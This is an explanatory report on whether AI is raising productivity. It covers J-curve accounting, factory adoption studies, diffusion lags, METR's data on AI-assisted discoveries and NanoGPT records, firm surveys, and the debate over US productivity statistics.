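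The same problem affects any delay that forecasters apply to AI. A forty-year delay ends in 2062 if it is counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but in the 1990s if it is counted from the beginning of AI research in the 1950s.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how a useful technology can make measured productivity fall before it rises. Firms that adopt the technology have to train staff, redesign procedures and write software for their own use. This work creates an intangible asset, such as a better way of organising production. The firm pays for the work immediately, but statisticians count little or none of the resulting asset as output.

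Imagine a company whose staff work 100 hours a week and normally make one product per hour. In years 2 and 3 they spend 10 of those hours on training and redesign. Each year's effort creates an asset worth 10 products, which adds 3 products a week in each of the next four years. (To keep the numbers small, the example treats one week as the whole year.)

| Year | Hours spent on production | Hours spent on training and redesign | Products made | Uncounted assets created | Measured output per hour | Output per hour, counting the assets |
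|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 106 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in year 2, although the staff produce as much value as before. It rises by 14% in year 4, and at least half of that rise occurs because people have returned to making things that statisticians count. The 6 extra products are real, so output per hour is correct in year 4. Measured TFP is too high because the extra products are a return on an asset the company paid for in years 2 and 3. Statisticians see the same number of workers and machines making more products, so they attribute the increase to greater efficiency.

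For a whole economy, the size of the error in each type of investment is:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = h × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here h is the uncounted investment that goes with each dollar of counted investment, and s is counted investment as a share of output. Suppose firms invest 1% of output in a new technology and another $3 in uncounted assets for every counted dollar. If that investment grows by 40% a year and capital by 20%, measured TFP growth is too low by 0.6 percentage points (3 × 0.01 × 20). If investment then stops growing while capital still grows by 10%, measured growth is too high by 0.3 points. The error disappears once investment and capital grow at the same rate, even if firms keep making uncounted investments.

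Nobody can observe h directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect assets missing from its accounts. After adjusting for the missing assets that accompany computer hardware and software, the researchers estimate that American TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. This implies that official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates.

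The estimates depend on share prices, which may also be high because a company faces little competition or because investors are too optimistic. The method would count some of that extra value as hidden productive assets, so it is risky to use during an investment boom.

In the 2018 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider whether uncounted AI investment could already explain slow American growth. To do so, uncounted output would have had to reach $107 billion in 2017, or $2.7 to $4.1 for every dollar of recorded company spending on AI. That ratio is plausible for computer-related investment, but AI spending had been several times smaller a few years earlier, so uncounted AI investment could not explain much of the slowdown before 2017. The J-curve is a reason to distrust weak productivity figures soon after a technology arrives, but it doesn't show that large gains will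 follow, because a technology that firms adopt at great cost and later abandon would produce the same early dip.

### American factories that adopted AI

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve in individual businesses. They and the US Census Bureau surveyed manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021, then linked the answers to records of output, employment and investment. About 23% of plants used some form of AI in 2021, mostly for tasks such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. The survey predates the spread of chatbots and coding agents.

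Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in a plant's AI use (roughly the typical difference between plants) was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity (TFP). But struggling plants might be more likely to try AI, so McElheran and colleagues also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a plant adopts AI but should not otherwise affect its productivity. With this method, the estimated loss was about 44%. This estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on that factor, and the researchers do not consider it typical of businesses that were well prepared for AI.

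The losses seem to be real, not just uncounted investment. Adopters held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff, which suggests disruption on the factory floor. Older plants had the largest losses. Many had stopped using management practices that had worked well, such as regular reviews of performance targets, and this explains about half of their loss in TFP. In the worked example, the missing output went into building a valuable asset, but a plant that drops a good routine may lose output without gaining an asset.

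Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. These figures cover only businesses that survived, so they make adoption look better than it was for all the businesses that tried it. McElheran and colleagues also don't know exactly when each business adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts. The paper is marked as preliminary, and the 44% figure in particular needs confirmation from other data.

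### Are new technologies spreading faster?

A technology has to reach people before it can raise their productivity. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that they adopted newer technologies sooner.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. The average lag is 41 years overall, but it fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

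Some of this fall may appear only because the data end too soon to include long lags for recent inventions, just as data on computer lifetimes can't yet include long lifetimes for models still on sale. That probably doesn't explain the whole decline, since lags had already shortened over the much longer period that Comin and Hobijn examined.

The lag also measures only when a technology arrives. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, separates arrival from intensity of use, which is how much a country uses a technology once it has it. A country with one telephone exchange has adopted the telephone, even if most of its businesses still send letters. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. The gap widened for older technologies but shows signs of narrowing for those invented after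 2000.

David's comparison of motors and computers gives less reason to expect faster change inside firms. Electric motors' share of factory power took 25 years to rise from about 0.5% to 38%, while computers' share of equipment services made the same rise in 18 years. But motors driving individual machines mattered most for productivity, and their share grew at almost the same rate between 1899 and 1914 as computers' share did decades later.

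### Which delays apply to AI?

AI avoids some of the delays that held back earlier technologies. Most users reach it through computers and phones they already own, so they don't have to wait for new wiring or buildings. AI is also improving much faster than steam engines did, so it may not need eighty years to become good enough for most uses. But easy access alone doesn't guarantee a quick gain. Computers were already on many desks in 1987, when Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

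Reorganisation could still take years. A company that uses AI to write reports faster will gain little if the same managers take just as long to approve them. Staff have to learn which answers to trust, and in medicine or engineering someone has to accept liability for mistakes. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers most often cited cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers, followed by a lack of expertise. More capable models may supply the uses and some of the expertise, but they do less about rules such as the Chinese proposal for a year of weather testing on every new car.

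In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not imply a small effect. They treat new AI methods, the products built on them, and people's use of those products as separate stages. Narayanan's slides add a fourth stage, adaptation, in which people and organisations change how they work. A better model speeds up only the start of this sequence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to trail capability by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

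*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that a slow start does not show that AI resembles earlier technologies, because its effects could begin gradually and then become much larger. The critic concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The two sides therefore disagree more about what AI may eventually do than about the next decade.

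The disagreement is partly about whether AI can help organizations adapt to it. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent can already write the software that connects it to a company's records, and it may be able to train staff or plan a new procedure. If so, better models would shorten the later stages too. People would still have to decide who is liable for an error, and managers would still have to agree to give up authority. The manufacturing study also shows that hasty changes can destroy routines that work.

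These delays apply much less to research inside AI companies. Anthropic's staff write software for a living, can use a new model before anyone else, and don't need outside customers to change their habits. METR's estimate that the company's pace has doubled is therefore compatible with weak national productivity figures. The historical delays are more useful for forecasting when the gains will reach other industries.

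Faster research may also take especially long to appear in national statistics. In a later article in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*, Crafts argues that the Industrial Revolution mattered mainly because it was "the invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run. He suggests AI could do the same by making research more productive. Yet British TFP grew by only about 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831.

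## Where gains from AI tools are visible so far

If AI speeds up research, the effect should appear first in discoveries, then in papers and software, later in the results of firms that use that work, and last in national statistics. By late 2026, the effect was clear in a few kinds of discovery and weak or disputed almost everywhere else.

### Public discoveries

In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, which plots every public series of discoveries they could find. They looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when they thought AI's effects might begin to show. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

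The sharpest change was in reports of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | 2026 reports that credit AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | about 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | about 11 times | at least 18 |
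| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | about 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | about 2.5 times | 26 |

The delay is short in this field because an agent can find a flaw overnight. Microsoft dates flaws by when it fixes and discloses them, so its series also includes repair time. Most of the rise at Microsoft and Firefox is not credited to AI. People may have used AI without reporting it, or searched harder because they feared attackers who use it.

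The number of reported flaws can rise much faster than the value of finding them. Most of cURL's 2026 reports had low severity. The number of more serious ones still rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026, but only 3 of those 14 credited AI. The security firm VulnCheck found that reported flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while flaws that attackers were known to have used rose 10%. The ratio of exploited to reported flaws therefore fell by about a quarter. Some of that fall may be temporary, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

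In mathematics, METR found a smaller acceleration and had more trouble measuring it. By August, AI had helped solve problems from two well-known lists. It had helped solve the Jacobian conjecture, a question about systems of polynomials that appears on Stephen Smale's 1998 list. It had also helped solve one problem and half of another from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. Problems on Green's list had been solved at a rate of just under two a year since 2019. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry showed no such change. Mathematicians had solved 17 of them, 13 by 2010, and AI was not credited in any of the solutions.

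Results from autumn 2026 strengthen the case that AI tools have produced gains in mathematics. In August, METR considered the seven Millennium Prize problems too sparse to show a trend, since mathematicians had solved only one since the list appeared in 2000. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, also cites the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, as an example of AI speeding up research.

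Both problems are on the Millennium list. If solutions had kept arriving at the old rate of one in 26 years, the chance of two in a given half-year would have been about 1 in 5,000. A single earlier solution is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but even at one solution every five years, two in half a year would be very unlikely. The proofs are good evidence of what AI can do at its best, but much weaker evidence of how much more a typical mathematician now produces.

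METR also examined seven series that track improvements to algorithms and found no clear change of slope in any of them. The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013 on fixed hardware, with no sign of acceleration. Its developers credit a language model with a single change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly, an AI system from Hiverge cut the record time by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

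Several of the other series could hardly have shown an effect yet. Gurobi, which sells software for planning and scheduling problems, publishes one speed comparison a year, and METR's data ended with the 2025 release. Nobody had improved the record for compressing a fixed file of Wikipedia text since October 2023, or the theoretical bound on the number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices since 2024. A public library of difficult optimization problems did receive new solutions regularly, but no faster than before. The lack of acceleration is therefore most informative for series with frequent updates, such as Stockfish and NanoGPT.

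### The NanoGPT record

In the NanoGPT contest, programmers train a small language model on eight specified chips until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. The time halved about every four and a half months on average.

Much of the progress behind that average came from catching up with existing techniques. METR (2026) classified every record by the origin of its main idea. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques contributed another factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. Progress nearly stopped between January and August 2025, then resumed a regular pace in September. METR considers it conceivable that people were using AI by then without crediting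 it.

By April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents, each with a human partner, and by August it credited a fifth. METR judged the first four to be shallow or moderate improvements, much like recent human ones. One agent did find that the program was ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The agents' efficiency is hard to judge because their makers did not disclose how much computing power the agents used or how many attempts failed. METR (2026) adds that public reports of such work favour successes.

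The Decoder reports a later total of 82 records and a 33-fold speedup. It also reports METR's estimate that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain. A 33-fold speedup is about 350 compounded gains of 1%, or 5,600 hours of work, which is only about three years of full-time work for one person. A large number of capable AI researchers should therefore be able to change the trend if they keep finding new ideas.

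So far, AI coding agents have been better at catching up with people than at moving far ahead of them. The AI company Prime Intellect ran two agents for two weeks on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents ran about 10,000 experiments and reached 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. In a later Prime Intellect test, agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps in about nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the record.

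An agent that gets that far in nine days may have saved a lot of labour, though some of the human ideas could have been in its training data. A series of records would not reflect any such saving, because it includes only results that beat the previous best. AI could improve greatly at this research for some time before the series changed.

### Why some fields sped up and others did not

METR proposes four explanations for the differences between fields. People may have spent much more on AI for finding vulnerabilities than for improving algorithms. In April, for example, Anthropic announced up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws. Language models may be better suited to some problems, either because developers trained them more heavily on similar work or because of the problems themselves. Companies may keep some discoveries secret. Finally, some fields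 may have records too poor to show a real acceleration.

Two of these explanations, secrecy and poor data, fit Stockfish badly. The program is open source, so its developers can't easily use an improvement while keeping it secret. Its data are excellent because an outside tester plays every new version 20,000 times against the same opponent. The remaining explanations are spending and difficulty. Prime Intellect's large experiment suggests that spending alone doesn't always produce a large improvement, but nobody seems to have spent comparable sums on chess. Giving the same model an equal budget in each field would help separate the effects of spending and difficulty.

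Secrecy is much more plausible for algorithms that train AI models, since it can give a company a commercial advantage. Anthropic also limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help develop the most advanced language models. Outsiders who enter public contests may therefore get less help from AI than Anthropic's own researchers.

### Papers, books and code

Brand (2026) studied research output more broadly in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, using twenty years of records and the full text of about 70,000 papers from arXiv. Researchers post papers on this website, often before a journal publishes them. The number of papers in arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but growth in most other fields had sped up only slightly, if at all.

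Researchers who had posted papers before 2020 were putting their names on more papers each year. But when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person was fairly flat, so much of the apparent gain came from larger teams. Papers also contained no more figures, tables or theorems than before.

Brand then asked AI models to look for errors in 4,800 mathematical proofs. If authors had already checked their proofs with similar tools, these models should have found fewer errors in recent papers. But the error rate was, if anything, higher in 2025 than in earlier years. This suggests that slow adoption was limiting the gains, since the tools could already catch errors that authors were leaving in.

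The number of papers has since risen quickly in some fields. METR counted 743 new combinatorics papers in July 2026, up from 377 in January and a monthly average of 368 in 2025. Brand published in June, too early to see much of this rise. New knowledge may not have grown as fast as the number of papers, because AI makes minor results easier to write up and mathematicians may now publish some that they would once have considered not worth the time.

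Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* summarises a study by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that new book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Quality rose among the top 1,000 monthly releases in each category, but not among the top 100. Readers can benefit from more good books even if the average gets worse, so neither the number of releases nor their average quality measures how much readers gain.

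In software, the gains from AI are smaller at stages closer to the user. Brand cites research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases. A release may also add little that users value. An increase in code like the one Anthropic reported can therefore appear long before a comparable increase in finished products, and may never lead to one.

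### What firms report

Most firms had not noticed a gain from AI by early 2026. Imas describes a survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

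Financial officers reported slightly larger gains. Salomé Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and estimated that AI had raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. They expected the effects to roughly double in 2026. However, the executives believed the gains were considerably larger than their firms' revenue implied, much as the developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their own speed.

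Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues found a larger effect in a study of more than 12,000 European firms. They estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average between 2019 and 2024. They compared European firms with similar American ones to separate the effect of AI from the tendency of better firms to adopt it. Both results could be right, since an executive could easily miss a 4% gain spread over several years among other changes.

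In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official employment records for 25,000 workers. They found no effect on earnings, hours or wages two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. These records don't measure output. If workers used the time they saved to do better work, or worked less hard, their recorded pay and hours could stay the same.

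The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) shows that public companies now mention AI more often when they explain improvements on earnings calls. Executives have an incentive to present their investments as successful, so these statements are better evidence of interest in AI than of its effect.

### The dispute over national productivity

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates output per hour in nonfarm businesses every quarter. Its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, from November 2026, reported 2.1% growth over the year to the third quarter. On 8 December, *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the figure to 2.4% because newer data showed higher output. Growth since late 2019 has averaged 2.3% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

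Economists disagree about whether AI contributed to the increase. In February Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve, argued in the *Financial Times* that the AI "take-off" had become visible. He estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. New data had lowered the estimate of job growth by about 403,000, while output remained strong. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation figures (Fortune, 2026).

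The economist Jason Furman had been sceptical but moved closer to Brynjolfsson's view in March. He cited, among other evidence, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate that productivity grew by 2.8% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. The bureau later lowered that estimate to 2.5% (Used Car News, *Productivity Increased in Q4*). In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) still sees a small effect but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

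*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Washington research institute CSIS, makes a detailed case against an AI effect on productivity. Luck compares the years since 2022 with 2013 to 2019. Output grew at almost the same rate in both periods, but hours grew more slowly in the later one. Luck attributes the slower growth in hours to firms keeping more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later holding back on hiring. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output grew much faster, at about 5% a year.

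Luck also cites the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of total factor productivity, which is adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. It grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries' productivity growth had sped up. But growth in hours worked later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers.

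This is good evidence that AI did not cause the first part of the increase. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because the detailed industry productivity data end in 2024, before coding agents became widely useful. Carollo and colleagues similarly judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent increase mostly has older causes, though they completed most of their analysis in June.

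The information industry, which includes software companies, may be an exception. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that the industry's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than the whole economy's. We would expect early gains there, but some AI developers' sales also count towards the software industry's output, so part of the increase may come from selling AI instead of using it.

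AI investment has had a clearer effect on demand. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said that spending on data centres was already pushing up inflation, but gave no date for the productivity gains that might later bring it down (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

### How large a gain has to be

A real gain can be too small to see in national figures. Suppose 30% of workers use AI and each saves 5% of their hours, close to the 5% to 6% that users reported in a survey Imas summarises. If they use all the saved time to produce more, output per hour across the economy rises by about 1.5% (30% × 5%). If this one-time increase is spread over three years, productivity growth is half a percentage point higher in each of those years and then returns to its old rate.

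Now suppose that productivity growth usually varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point. An average over n years then has a standard error of 1/√n points. For an increase of g points a year to be two standard errors above the old trend, it has to last for:

n = (2/g)² years

Half a point would have to last for 16 years. The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions. In every case, the gain arrives over three years.

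| Workers who use AI | Hours each saves | Saved time spent producing more | Total gain | Extra growth per year (points) | Years needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | Half | 0.75% | 0.25 | 64 |
| 30% | 5% | All | 1.5% | 0.5 | 16 |
| 60% | 5% | All | 3% | 1 | 4 |
| 60% | 10% | All | 6% | 2 | 1 |

Only the gain in the last row would stand out before it had fully arrived. The calculation also makes gains look easier to detect than they are, because it assumes that economists know the old trend exactly and that the data contain no errors. Revisions changed annual growth by 0.3 points for both the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the extra growth in the original example. BLS first estimated growth in the year to the third quarter of 2025 at only 1.9%, so the difference between two ordinary readings can exceed half a point.

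In March Furman found that the level of productivity was 2.2% above the Congressional Budget Office's January 2020 forecast. A 1.5% gain from AI would fit within that gap, but so would the effects of the pandemic, changes in hiring and many other events. Economists might therefore never be able to identify a one-time gain of this size from national totals, even if it lasted indefinitely. They could detect it much sooner with data on individual firms and workers, if they could find a fair comparison group.

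### Gains that stay inside companies

Some of the largest gains may be in AI companies' own research, where outsiders have the least data. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training process that made the company's systems over 15% more efficient at generating text. The public knows about this only because OpenAI announced it, and the company could have used the savings to lower prices, increase profits or run more experiments without explaining their source.

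National accounts don't directly show when AI makes a company's own research more productive, because statisticians generally value that research by what it costs. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research in each of two successive years, and AI makes the research twice as productive in the second. The accounts record about $1 billion of investment in both years. The extra progress raises measured output only if it later leads to better products, lower prices or higher sales.

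Even then, statisticians would probably record the gain in the industries that use the product, without linking it to the research that produced it. Some gains would never appear in the statistics. If a company makes an algorithm 20% more efficient but replaces it before releasing a model, no customer uses the improvement.
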